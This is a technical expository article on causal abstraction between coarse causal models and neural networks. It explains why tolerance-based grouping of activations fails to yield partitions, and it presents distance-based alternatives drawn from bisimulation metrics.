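# Graded abstraction error: scoring how well a coarse causal model matches a neural network, instead of sorting activations into equivalence classes

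## Causal models of a network and exact abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a coarse account of causes and effects correctly describes a more detailed system. For example, climate scientists can describe patterns in detailed wind and temperature maps as El Niño. Similarly, neural network researchers can describe millions of activations (the numbers that a network's units produce on a given input) as a short algorithm.

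Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation, change it and observe the effects, but that doesn't give them an account of the network short enough to reason with. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers without error. One might guess that it adds the first two inputs, holds the third separately, and then combines the two results. That guess is a small causal model, and the network's correct sums don't show whether it is true, since many other procedures give the same sums. There is a precise answer to when a coarse causal model describes a network correctly, and any account of models that are only nearly right has to start from that answer.

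### A network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces the equations of one or more variables with chosen constants. The other equations stay the same and determine the remaining values.

A feed-forward network, in which signals run from input to output without loops, fits this definition. Its variables are the inputs and the activations, and its equations are the ones that compute each layer from the layer before. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as three successive steps, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$ and $Y = f_3(H_2)$. The network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every later value. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) cautions that treating a network as a causal model gives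 a meaning to interventions on its computation, but does not establish whether the network has found any causes in the outside world.

A network with two inputs and three units is enough to show how everything works:

$$A = 2X_1 + X_2, \qquad B = X_1 + 2X_2, \qquad Y = A + B.$$

$A$ and $B$ are hidden units and $Y$ is the output. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the nonlinear function that real networks apply to most activations. On the input (1, 2), the hidden units are 4 and 5, and the output is 9. Forcing $A$ to 10 changes the output to 15, because $B$ stays at 5 and the equation for $Y$ still adds the two. Running the network on an input is also an intervention, which forces $X_1$ and $X_2$.

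### The exact condition

Suppose someone proposes a coarser model of this network, with a single variable $S$ in place of the two hidden units:

$$S = 3X_1 + 3X_2, \qquad Y = S.$$

The network is the low-level model, $L$, and the proposed coarse model is the high-level model, $H$. Comparing them requires two maps. The abstraction map $\tau$ turns a state of the network (the full list of its values) into a state of the coarse model. Here it keeps the inputs and the output and adds the hidden activations: $\tau(x_1, x_2, a, b, y) = (x_1, x_2, a+b, y)$. This discards detail by design. Hidden activations of (10, 2) and (5, 7) both give $S = 12$, so two network states that differ only in this respect fall into the same cell, a set of low-level states that $\tau$ maps to the same high-level state. The second map, $\omega$, matches interventions on $L$ with interventions on $H$. Forcing the hidden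 units to (10, 2) corresponds to forcing $S$ to 12.

Write $L(i)$ for the state that the network reaches under an intervention $i$, and likewise for $H$. The high-level model is an exact abstraction if

$$\tau(L(i)) = H(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

An abstraction is exact if intervening on the network and then abstracting the resulting state with $\tau$ always gives the same high-level state as abstracting the intervention with $\omega$ and then running the coarse model. This can be drawn as a square, with the network intervention at the bottom left, the state it leads to at the bottom right, and their high-level counterparts directly above them. Running a model moves from left to right and translating moves up, so the two procedures are two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*,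 call this requirement "the fundamental rule of abstraction", though they note that the field has no consensus on which of several closely related definitions suits which situation.

Here are both routes for four interventions on the small network, all with the input (1, 2):

| Intervention on the network | Network state $(X_1, X_2, A, B, Y)$ | The same state after $\tau$ | Matching high-level intervention | High-level state $(X_1, X_2, S, Y)$ |
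|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | (1, 2, 4, 5, 9) | (1, 2, 9, 9) | Input only | (1, 2, 9, 9) |
| Force $(A, B)$ to (10, 2) | (1, 2, 10, 2, 12) | (1, 2, 12, 12) | Force $S$ to 12 | (1, 2, 12, 12) |
| Force $(A, B)$ to (5, 7) | (1, 2, 5, 7, 12) | (1, 2, 12, 12) | Force $S$ to 12 | (1, 2, 12, 12) |
| Force $Y$ to 0 | (1, 2, 4, 5, 0) | (1, 2, 9, 0) | Force $Y$ to 0 | (1, 2, 9, 0) |

The four rows don't prove the general case, but the full check is short. With no intervention on the hidden units, their sum is $3X_1 + 3X_2$, which is what the equation for $S$ gives. If an intervention sets them to $a$ and $b$, both models output $a + b$. Setting $Y$ has no effect upstream in either model. The square therefore commutes for every intervention of these kinds, on every input.

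The table has no row for forcing $A$ alone because no single forced value of $S$ corresponds to that intervention. With $A$ fixed at 10, the sum of the hidden units is $10 + X_1 + 2X_2$, which still varies with the input. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes such cases as partial interventions on a high-level variable, and because of them the definition covers only allowed interventions. The restriction can be needed at the high level too. The paper's example is the ideal gas law, where it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature of a gas while holding its pressure and volume constant.

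Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that exactness means almost nothing when the set of allowed interventions is too small. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and only one setting of the outside conditions has nonzero probability, then two unrelated models each count as an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern fix this by letting $\tau$ determine which interventions match and requiring every high-level state to be the image of some low-level state. Asiaee's $\omega$ instead runs downward, mapping each coarse intervention to an operation on the network. The condition in *Parasite Features* (2026) is weaker because it compares only the two models' outputs, after replacing activations with those that another input produces, and does not require the intermediate variables to match.

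A small change to the network can break the exact condition. Suppose the output equation of the small network becomes $Y = A + 1.1B$. Forcing the hidden units to (10, 2) now gives an output of 12.2, while (5, 7) gives 12.7. Since $S$ is 12 in both cases, no equation that computes $Y$ from $S$ can give both outputs. Beckers and Halpern state the general rule that one may not replace several variables by their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

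*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) motivates its theory with a well-known example from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that a higher total was harmful and others that it was protective. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kind the diet raises, so "raise total cholesterol" does not specify a definite intervention.

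### Constructive abstraction

In the small network, $\tau$ combines the two hidden units into $S$ and leaves every other variable unchanged. A high-level model is a constructive abstraction if the exact condition holds and the low-level variables can be divided into disjoint groups that each determine the value of one high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, and the high-level model omits these unmapped variables.

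Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a nonlinear network and a high-level model made of logic gates. The network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether the first pair and the second pair stand in the same relation: both equal or both unequal. Its units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Two units in the first hidden layer compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Their sum is the difference between the first two inputs, $d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$. Two more units do the same for the second pair and give $d_2$. After a second hidden layer the output is

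$$\text{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2\big),$$

which comes to 0.01 when exactly one pair is unequal and to 0 otherwise. The high-level model has a variable $B_1$ that is 1 when the first two inputs are equal, a variable $B_2$ for the second pair, and an output $C$ that is 1 when $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. The abstraction map reads $B_1$ off the first two hidden units (1 if their activations are equal, 0 if not), treats $B_2$ likewise, and sets $C$ to 1 when the network's output is zero. The second hidden layer is unmapped.

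This abstraction is exact as long as we force hidden units only to activations that some input produces, but it fails outside that range. For example, no input of 0s and 1s sets both of the first two units to 1. If we force both to 1 while the second pair of inputs is equal, the network outputs 0.02, which translates to $C = 0$. But the high-level model gives $C = 1$, because the two units' activations are equal and so $B_1 = 1$.

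Trained networks are rarely so tidy. The same paper reports that, for a network trained on this kind of task, researchers found no constructive abstraction built from whole units. They found one after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that the groups consisted of directions in activation space instead of individual units. The definitions still apply because the rotation only expresses the low-level model in different variables, without losing information.

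Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, break the grouping of variables into three operations. The first drops the unmapped variables and links their causes directly to their effects. The second joins each group into a single variable that still records every activation in it. The third merges values of the joined variable. For the network with the two pairs of inputs, this means removing the second hidden layer, joining the first layer's units two by two, and reducing each joined variable to "equal" or "unequal". They also construct by hand a larger network for the same task, in which each input is one of three shapes instead of 0 or 1. Their code checks the exact condition exhaustively on all 81 inputs, on $81^2$ interventions that force one intermediate variable, and on $81^3$ that force both.

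The third operation, merging values, is where an abstraction most easily goes wrong, as one of their examples shows. A network with three hidden units computes the larger of two positive numbers. The units are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and the output is half their sum. They drop the third unit, join the first two into one variable, and merge that variable's values into a single bit that records which input is larger. The resulting coarse model outputs $x_1$ if the bit is 1 and $x_2$ if it is 0, which is correct on every input as long as there is no intervention. But suppose the network runs on (1, 2) with the first two units forced to 5 and 0, the activations they have on (6, 1). The third unit stays at 3, so the network outputs 4, while the coarse model with its bit forced to 1 outputs 1. They disagree because the network's output depends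 on the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its sign, and the bit keeps only the sign. The first two operations are exact in this example, but the third is exact only if nobody intervenes on the variable it creates, which is a serious restriction on a model meant to predict interventions.

### Chains of exact abstractions

One can abstract a model and then abstract the result again. Exact abstractions survive this without loss: if $M$ is an exact abstraction of $L$, and $H$ is an exact abstraction of $M$, then $H$ is an exact abstraction of $L$ under the combined map. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this as their Lemma 5. Beckers and Halpern prove it again, as Theorem 3.9, for a stricter relation that has to hold whatever probabilities one assigns to the outside conditions. The argument takes one line. With $\tau_1$ and $\omega_1$ for the first step and $\tau_2$ and $\omega_2$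 for the second,

$$\tau_2\big(\tau_1(L(i))\big) = \tau_2\big(M(\omega_1(i))\big) = H\big(\omega_2(\omega_1(i))\big).$$

The first equality holds because the first step is exact, and the second holds because the second step is exact. We only need to check that $\omega_1(i)$ is an intervention that the second step allows.

The small network from earlier (in its original form, with $Y = A + B$) can be abstracted a second time. The first abstraction kept $X_1$ and $X_2$ and had $S = 3X_1 + 3X_2$. The second also groups the inputs into $R = X_1 + X_2$ and allows interventions only on both inputs together, which gives the model $S = 3R$ and $Y = S$. The inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) both give $R = 3$, and the original network outputs 9 on each, as the new model predicts. This works because each input contributes three times its value to the hidden layer's total. It is a two-unit case of an example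 that Beckers and Halpern take from Rubenstein and colleagues, which uses averages instead of sums and requires every column of the weight matrix to have the same sum. If $B$ were $X_1 + 3X_2$, the first abstraction would still work, with $S = 3X_1 + 4X_2$, but the second would fail because the same two inputs would give 11 and 12.

The one-line proof requires equality at both steps. The standard way to measure how close two unequal states are is a metric. A metric $d$ assigns to every pair of states a non-negative number that is zero only when the states are identical and that doesn't depend on their order. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$, so going through a third state is never shorter than going directly.

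Suppose the small network has $Y = A + 1.1B$, the coarse equation is still $Y = S$, and $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all the high-level variables. The two routes around the square then end 0.2 apart when the hidden units are forced to (10, 2), and 0.7 apart when they are forced to (5, 7). An abstraction error turns such distances into one number for the whole model.

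## Grouping activations by their effects, and why a tolerance breaks the grouping

When the small network's output became $Y = A + 1.1B$, the coarse variable $S = A + B$ stopped working because it put hidden activations with different outputs into the same cell. We can instead group activations by their outputs, putting two settings of the hidden units in the same cell exactly when forcing either of them gives the same $Y$. Each cell is then a line along which $A + 1.1B$ is constant, and the variable that labels the cells, $S' = A + 1.1B$, gives an exact abstraction of the altered network.

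This recipe builds the coarse variable from the network's behaviour, so nobody has to guess it. But it has problems when nearly equal outputs must count as the same, as they usually must for trained networks.

### The causal partition

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, worked out the recipe for images that trigger a behaviour. The image $I$ is a list of pixels, and the behaviour $T$ either happens or doesn't. They write $\text{man}(I = i)$ for changing the pixels to image $i$ while leaving the rest of the world alone. Two images $i$ and $j$ share a cell of the causal partition if and only if

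$$P(T \mid \text{man}(I = i)) = P(T \mid \text{man}(I = j)).$$

The "visual cause" of the behaviour is a variable whose values label these cells. It keeps exactly the information in the image that makes a difference to $T$.

The definition concerns manipulated images because observation alone can mislead. In the paper's main example, a hidden factor draws a vertical bar in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely by a separate route. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely through the image itself. The two bars predict the behaviour equally well, but painting a vertical bar into an image doesn't affect the behaviour, so the causal partition only separates images with a horizontal bar from those without one. Grouping images by $P(T \mid I)$, the probability of the behaviour given the observed image, also separates images with a vertical bar from those without. Chalupka and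 colleagues prove that, for all but a vanishingly small set of probability distributions, the causal partition can be formed by merging cells of this observational partition without splitting any. An experimenter can therefore sort images using passive data and then run one experiment per cell instead of one per image. Someone who has a network's weights needs this shortcut less, since an intervention takes about as much compute as an ordinary run.

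For a network, the states to be grouped are activations, and the effect of an activation is the distribution over outputs that results from forcing it. If we force a whole layer of a feed-forward network, the later layers depend only on the forced values. If we force only some of the units, the others still vary with the input, so the effect is an average over inputs, which can hide differences on individual inputs. Suppose the output is $A \cdot B$, and $B$ is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Forcing $A$ to 1 and forcing $A$ to −1 both give an output of 1 half the time, so the definition puts the two values in one cell, although they give opposite outputs on every input.

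### Learning the cells from data

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) later extended the definition to effects that are themselves high-dimensional, such as recordings from many neurons. Two cause states share a cell if manipulating the system into either gives the same distribution over effects. Two effect states share a cell if they are equally likely under every manipulation. The paper proves that this pair of partitions is the coarsest description that still lets one recover exactly the probability of every effect state under every manipulation.

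Their algorithm learns both partitions from experimental pairs $(i_1, j_1), \dots, (i_N, j_N)$, where the experimenter chose each $i$ and recorded the $j$ that followed:

1. Estimate the probability density of each effect state under each manipulation. The authors compressed the data with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow layer, and then smoothed the data points into a density.
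2. Describe each cause state $i$ by the list of densities it gives to all the recorded effects, $[P(j_1 \mid \text{man}(i)), \dots, P(j_N \mid \text{man}(i))]$. Describe each effect state by its densities under all the recorded manipulations.
3. Cluster the cause lists, and separately the effect lists. Nobody knows the number of cells in advance, so it is safer to make too many clusters than too few.
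4. Count how often each effect cluster follows each cause cluster. This gives a small table of probabilities, which is less noisy than the original densities because each entry pools many data points.
5. Merge cause clusters with similar rows in this table, and effect clusters with similar columns.
6. Train a classifier on the labelled data, so that it can assign new states to cells.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar in an image made one group of neurons fire a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same group fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fired in a rhythm of their own half the time, regardless of the image. The 10,000 images were split equally among those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both and neither, and the algorithm recovered the correct four causes and four effects.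 Clustering the raw recordings would have split each effect in two, according to whether the other neurons were firing rhythmically.

The merging step needs a tolerance. The authors merged clusters when the KL divergence between their probability lists fell below a threshold. For distributions $p$ and $q$, this divergence is $\sum_x p(x) \ln (p(x)/q(x))$. They add that merging by hand works best in practice, since there are so few clusters.

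In the simulation, a wide range of tolerances would have given the same four cells, because clusters either had the same effect or very different ones, apart from estimation noise. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and has a maximum of 1. If the two bars act independently, the four causes in the simulation are all at least 0.8 apart on this measure.

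### Why the grouping needs a tolerance, and what the tolerance does to it

A network's activations have no such gaps to rely on, at least not by design. The difficulty can be set out as a short argument:

1. Two different activations almost never have exactly equal effects.
2. A grouping with fewer cells than activations therefore has to count effects as equivalent when they differ by at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$.
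3. The relation "differs by at most $\varepsilon$" is reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive.
4. The relation "is in the same cell as" is transitive for every partition.

It follows that the tolerance does not by itself define a partition.

In the small network, two activations drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the plane have the same output with probability zero, even though infinitely many activations share each output. This is because the activations that share an output form a line, which has no area. Most networks also output more than one number. If a hidden layer has 1,000 units and the output consists of 50,000 probabilities, there is usually no reason for two activations to agree on all 50,000, and each cell of the causal partition may hold a single activation. Exact ties do occur where the effect is flat. For example, a ReLU unit turns the inputs −1 and −2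 into zero, so later layers receive the same value from it in both cases.

Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, also point out that in social data, if every state has its own effect, no two states share a cell and the partition is trivial. For continuous outcomes such as income, they divide the outcome into intervals and compare the probability of each interval. This makes the list of outcomes finite, but two states still share a cell only if they give exactly equal probabilities to every interval, so the partition can still be trivial.

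Grouping by exact equality can also go against common sense in tiny examples. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, imagine three options, smoking Marlboro, smoking another brand and not smoking, with a distribution over age at death for each. The two brands' distributions are 0.004 apart in total variation, while Marlboro and not smoking are 0.25 apart, yet the causal partition keeps all three options separate. Kinney and Watson prefer to group options by their usefulness to a particular person, with the options that have the highest expected utility in one cell and the rest in another. With their numbers, the two brands have expected utilities of about 1,772 and 1,729, and not smoking has 1,947, so the brands end up together. This rule gives a partition because having the highest expected utility is also an exact property. But it is just as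 sensitive to small differences between the best options. Without the option of not smoking, it would put the two brands in different cells.

Equivalence within a tolerance is reflexive and symmetric, since an effect differs from itself by zero and the difference between two effects doesn't depend on their order. But it isn't always transitive, because $x$ can be equivalent to $y$, and $y$ to $z$, without $x$ being equivalent to $z$. Zhang and Zhu (2012), in *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity*, give an example with three states that never change and produce observations 1, 2 and 3, respectively. With a tolerance of 1, the first state is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third are not equivalent because their observations differ by 2.

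Cells can't behave like this, because they don't overlap. If $x$ and $y$ share a cell, and $y$ and $z$ share a cell, these are the same cell, the one that contains $y$. So $x$ and $z$ share it too, whether or not their effects are close.

### Eleven activations and three repairs

Suppose the output is yes or no, and forcing each of eleven activations gives "yes" with these probabilities:

$$0.10,\ 0.18,\ 0.26,\ 0.34,\ 0.42,\ 0.50,\ 0.58,\ 0.66,\ 0.74,\ 0.82,\ 0.90.$$

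The tolerance is 0.10, so neighbouring activations, which differ by 0.08, are equivalent, but activations two places apart, which differ by 0.16, are not. Ten of the 55 possible pairs are equivalent.

No partition here meets our goal of putting every equivalent pair together and keeping every other pair apart, because putting all ten neighbouring pairs together forces everything into one cell. Any repair therefore has to separate some equivalent pairs or group some pairs that aren't equivalent. The table compares five partitions that result from three repairs.

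| Rule | Cells (by effect) | Largest difference within a cell | Equivalent pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link chains of neighbours | All eleven together | 0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| Bins with edges at 0.10, 0.20, … | {0.10, 0.18}, {0.50, 0.58}, seven single activations | 0.08 | 8 of 10 |
| Bins with edges at 0.05, 0.15, … | {0.26, 0.34}, {0.66, 0.74}, seven single activations | 0.08 | 8 of 10 |
| All members within tolerance, starting from 0.10 | {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34}, …, {0.74, 0.82}, {0.90} | 0.08 | 5 of 10 |
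| All members within tolerance, starting from 0.90 | {0.10}, {0.18, 0.26}, …, {0.66, 0.74}, {0.82, 0.90} | 0.08 | 5 of 10 |

The most direct repair is to put two activations in the same cell whenever a chain of equivalent neighbours connects them, which makes the relation transitive. The resulting cell contains an activation that almost always gives "no" and another that almost always gives "yes", with effects that differ by eight times the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance doesn't help much, because the number of cells jumps from one at 0.08 or above to eleven just below 0.08.

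**Fixed bins.** We can divide the range of effects into fixed intervals and group activations whose effects fall in the same one, instead of comparing activations with each other. This relation is transitive, which David Abel's transitive state abstractions in reinforcement learning rely on, and effects in one bin never differ by more than its width. But the bins separate 0.18 from 0.26, which are within tolerance, because an edge happens to lie between them. Moving all the edges by 0.05 groups 0.26 with 0.34 and separates 0.10 from 0.18, even though the activations and their effects on the output haven't changed. There can be a good reason for an edge. For example, if the network answers "yes" whenever that probability exceeds 0.5, an edge at 0.5 marks a real change in its answer. The definition of the causal partition doesn't provide such a reason, so whoever chooses the edges has to justify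 them.

**All members within tolerance.** This rule accepts a cell only if every pair of activations in it is equivalent. In the example, a cell can then hold at most two activations, so the eleven activations need at least six cells, with five pairs and one activation left over. The leftover can be the first, third, fifth, seventh, ninth or eleventh activation, so six partitions have the fewest cells, and the tolerance doesn't determine which to choose. Each activation except the first and last shares a cell with its left neighbour in some of these partitions and with its right neighbour in others. If we also allow more than six cells, 144 partitions satisfy the rule.

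Huang and colleagues loosen the requirement differently. They show that states can always be grouped into cells so that, for most pairs of a cause cell and an effect cell, the average effect over any sizeable part of the cells is close to the average over the whole. Individual states can still differ greatly from their cell's average. To analyse real data, they used k-means, a standard method that divides data into as many clusters as the user asks for. In a job-training study, they asked for two, three and then four. This method always yields a partition, but the user has to choose the number of cells.

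The KL threshold adds two further complications. KL divergence isn't symmetric. It is 0.0250 from 0.10 to 0.18 but 0.0295 from 0.18 to 0.10, so with a threshold of 0.027, whether the two activations are equivalent depends on which one comes first. KL divergence also depends on where in the range the effects lie. From 0.42 to 0.50, which is also a difference of 0.08, it is only 0.0129. A threshold of 0.02 would therefore link activations in the middle of the list but not those at the ends.

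### Why chain-linking always fails on a continuous space

On a continuous activation space, chain-linking puts all activations in a single cell whenever their effects vary continuously. The single cell in the eleven-activation example is therefore not just a result of choosing a list with no gaps.

Let $X$ be the space of activations, let $e(x)$ be the effect of activation $x$, and let $d$ be a metric on effects, such as total variation distance. Suppose that $e$ is continuous and that $X$ is connected, meaning it cannot be split into two non-empty open sets. (A set is open if, for each point in it, the set also contains all points close enough to that point.) The space of all lists of $n$ real numbers is connected. For any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and any activation $x$, let $C$ be the set of activations reachable from $x$ by a finite chain in which each step changes the effect by at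 most $\varepsilon$. Chain-linking puts $x$ in the cell $C$.

The set $C$ is open. If $y$ is in $C$, then by continuity every activation near enough to $y$ has an effect within $\varepsilon$ of $e(y)$. The chain that reaches $y$ therefore extends by one step to any of these activations, so they are in $C$ too.

The rest of the space is also open. If $z$ is outside $C$, every activation near enough to $z$ has an effect within $\varepsilon$ of $e(z)$. None of these activations can be in $C$, because then one more step would reach $z$, and $z$ would be in $C$ too.

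Thus $C$ and its complement are both open. Since $X$ is connected, one of them must be empty. $C$ contains $x$, so its complement is empty and $C$ is the whole space.

The proof works for any positive tolerance $\varepsilon$. A smaller tolerance only makes the chains longer, because getting from an effect of 0.10 to one of 0.90 takes at least $0.80/\varepsilon$ steps. Continuity is a mild condition, since the operations of most networks are continuous, including those that produce the output probabilities.

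There are two ways around the result. One is to use an effect that changes in jumps, such as the network's top answer. Exact equality then gives a small number of cells, so no tolerance is needed. The other is to consider only a finite set of recorded activations, which isn't connected. Chain-linking can then find several cells, separated by gaps in the recorded effects, but where the gaps are due to sparse data, more data will close them. In the example, a tolerance of 0.07 gives eleven cells. If we record ten more activations whose effects lie halfway between the existing ones, the same tolerance gives one cell.

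### Replacing equivalence by a distance

Researchers who study probabilistic systems met this problem long before it came up in work on neural networks. They responded by measuring how far apart two states are instead of asking whether they are equivalent.

Bisimulation is often defined on a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty with a set of states and a set of actions. Each action $a$ in state $s$ brings an immediate reward $r_s^a$ and leads to a next state drawn from a distribution $P_s^a$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from $s$ onwards under the best possible choices, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step of delay. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving to each class of bisimilar states. Like the causal partition, bisimulation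 groups states by what follows from them.

Bisimilarity is just as fragile. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) describes a process in which two states lead with some probability to a third, the only one that can carry a reward. If that reward is zero, all the states are bisimilar, but if it is even slightly positive, the first two are bisimilar only when they lead to the third with exactly equal probability. The probabilities in such models usually come from measurements, so we can't expect them to match exactly.

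Ferns and colleagues replace the relation with a distance that satisfies

$$d(s, s') = \max_a \big( c_R\, R_a(s, s') + c_T\, K_a(s, s') \big).$$

Here $R_a(s, s')$ is the absolute difference between the rewards $r_s^a$ and $r_{s'}^a$. The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ weigh immediate rewards against later ones, and add up to at most 1. $K_a(s, s')$ is the Kantorovich distance between $P_s^a$ and $P_{s'}^a$, which is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Since $K_a$ depends on $d$, $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, and is defined as the smallest distance that satisfies it. Starting with a distance of zero between all states and applying the right-hand side $n$ times gives a result within $c_T^n$ of $d$. The distance $d(s, s')$ is zero exactly when $s$ and $s'$ are bisimilar.

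For example, let $v$ be a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and $u$ a state that never gives any reward. State $s$ gives no immediate reward and moves to $v$ with probability 0.30 and otherwise to $u$. State $t$ does the same with probability 0.31. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$. The distance between $u$ and $v$ solves $d = 0.1 + 0.9d$, so it is 1. Turning the next-state distribution of $s$ into that of $t$ requires moving 0.01 of probability from $u$ to $v$, so the distance between the distributions is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. Hence $d(s, t) = 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. Bisimulation would only classify $s$ and $t$ as different, without measuring how much they differ.

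The distance also limits how much the difference can matter. Ferns and colleagues prove that, when $\gamma$ is at most $c_T$,

$$c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s, s').$$

In the small case, $v$ is worth 10, so the values are $0.9 \times 0.30 \times 10 = 2.70$ and $0.9 \times 0.31 \times 10 = 2.79$. They differ by 0.09, the largest difference that a distance of 0.009 allows.

*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), by the same authors, extends the theory to continuous state spaces. It proves that small changes to the rewards and transition probabilities cause only small changes in the distance, a stability that bisimulation lacks. Its worked example has a state for every number between 0 and 1, and the distance between states $x$ and $y$ is $|x - y|/(1-c)$, where $c$ is again a discount factor. The distance avoids two problems with grouping these states. Bisimulation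 leaves every state in a cell of its own, because no two are at distance zero, and chain-linking with any tolerance would merge them all, by the argument above.

A distance can still be unstable if it gives the far future full weight. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version without discounting. In one example, the states in each of two pairs are 0.05 apart. When the transition probabilities change slightly, the distance for one pair grows in proportion to the change, while the distance for the other jumps to 1. Such jumps are possible because tiny probabilities add up over unlimited time. A process that has a 0.001 probability of leaving a loop at each step will eventually leave it, but if that probability falls to zero, the process stays there forever. For states at distance zero, the paper shows that the distance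 is stable if and only if the two states can be run side by side, with their random choices matched, so that they are certain to end up in the same state. It also gives a fast algorithm that decides stability for any pair. Discounting prevents such jumps, and in a feed-forward network with a fixed number of layers, small probabilities don't have unlimited time to add up.

### Tolerances that add

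Another option is to keep the tolerance and give up transitivity. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares eight approximate versions of bisimulation for Markov chains, which are systems that move at random between labelled states. The versions fall into two groups. Four are additive: if $s$ is equivalent to $t$ with tolerance $\varepsilon_1$, and $t$ to $u$ with tolerance $\varepsilon_2$, then $s$ is equivalent to $u$ with tolerance $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. The best known of these, $\varepsilon$-bisimulation, relates two states if they have the same label and, for any set of states $A$, each state's probability of moving into $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the other's probability of moving to states related to those in $A$. The other four versions require transitivity, so that one can collapse each class into a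 single state to get a smaller model.

Their example of why transitivity may be undesirable is similar to the one with eleven activations. In a row of states $s_0, \dots, s_n$, neighbouring states are equivalent with tolerance $1/n$, but $s_0$ moves to a particular state with probability 0 and $s_n$ moves there with probability 1.

Requiring transitivity anyway causes several problems. There may be no largest transitive relation. With three states in a row, one can group the middle state with either of the others but not with both, as with the five pairs and a leftover. Tolerances also no longer add. The transitive relations can even distinguish between two models that are exactly bisimilar. For at least three of these relations, deciding whether two models are related is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for large models.

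Additive versions can also suffer from chain-linking. One of them compares only the probabilities of moving to sets that are closed under the relation, meaning that they contain everything related to any of their members. A row of states, each close to the next, then counts as a single closed set, and Spork and colleagues show that this can relate two states that behave completely differently.

A tolerance also guarantees less the further ahead one looks. If two states are $\varepsilon$-bisimilar, the probabilities of any event decided within $k$ steps differ by at most $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$, and this bound is tight. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one step and about 0.63 after a hundred.

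The effect of a tolerance also depends on which quantity it applies to. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) considers systems in which each transition has a rate. Under an older definition with one tolerance for all rates, changing a rate from 10 to 11 requires a tolerance of 1, even though the change hardly affects the system. But that tolerance also permits a change that cuts the probability of another transition from 1/2 to 1/21. The paper therefore uses an absolute tolerance for transition probabilities and a relative one for how quickly the system leaves a state, and shows that the resulting relation is additive in both.

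Any additive tolerance can be turned into a distance. *Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (Forster, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance between two states as the infimum of the tolerances at which they are equivalent, so the states are equivalent at every tolerance above that distance. For any two of the eleven activations, the distance is the difference between their effects.

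With a distance, the triangle inequality does the work that transitivity does for an equivalence relation. If $d(x, y) \le \varepsilon$ and $d(y, z) \le \delta$, then

$$d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the inequality reduces to ordinary transitivity, which is why exact equality gives a partition. With a positive tolerance, one can still reason from $x$ to $y$ to $z$, but each step increases the bound on the difference. The ten steps from the first of the eleven activations to the last give a bound of $10 \times 0.08 = 0.80$, which equals the true difference. Chain-linking uses the same ten steps but ignores this total.

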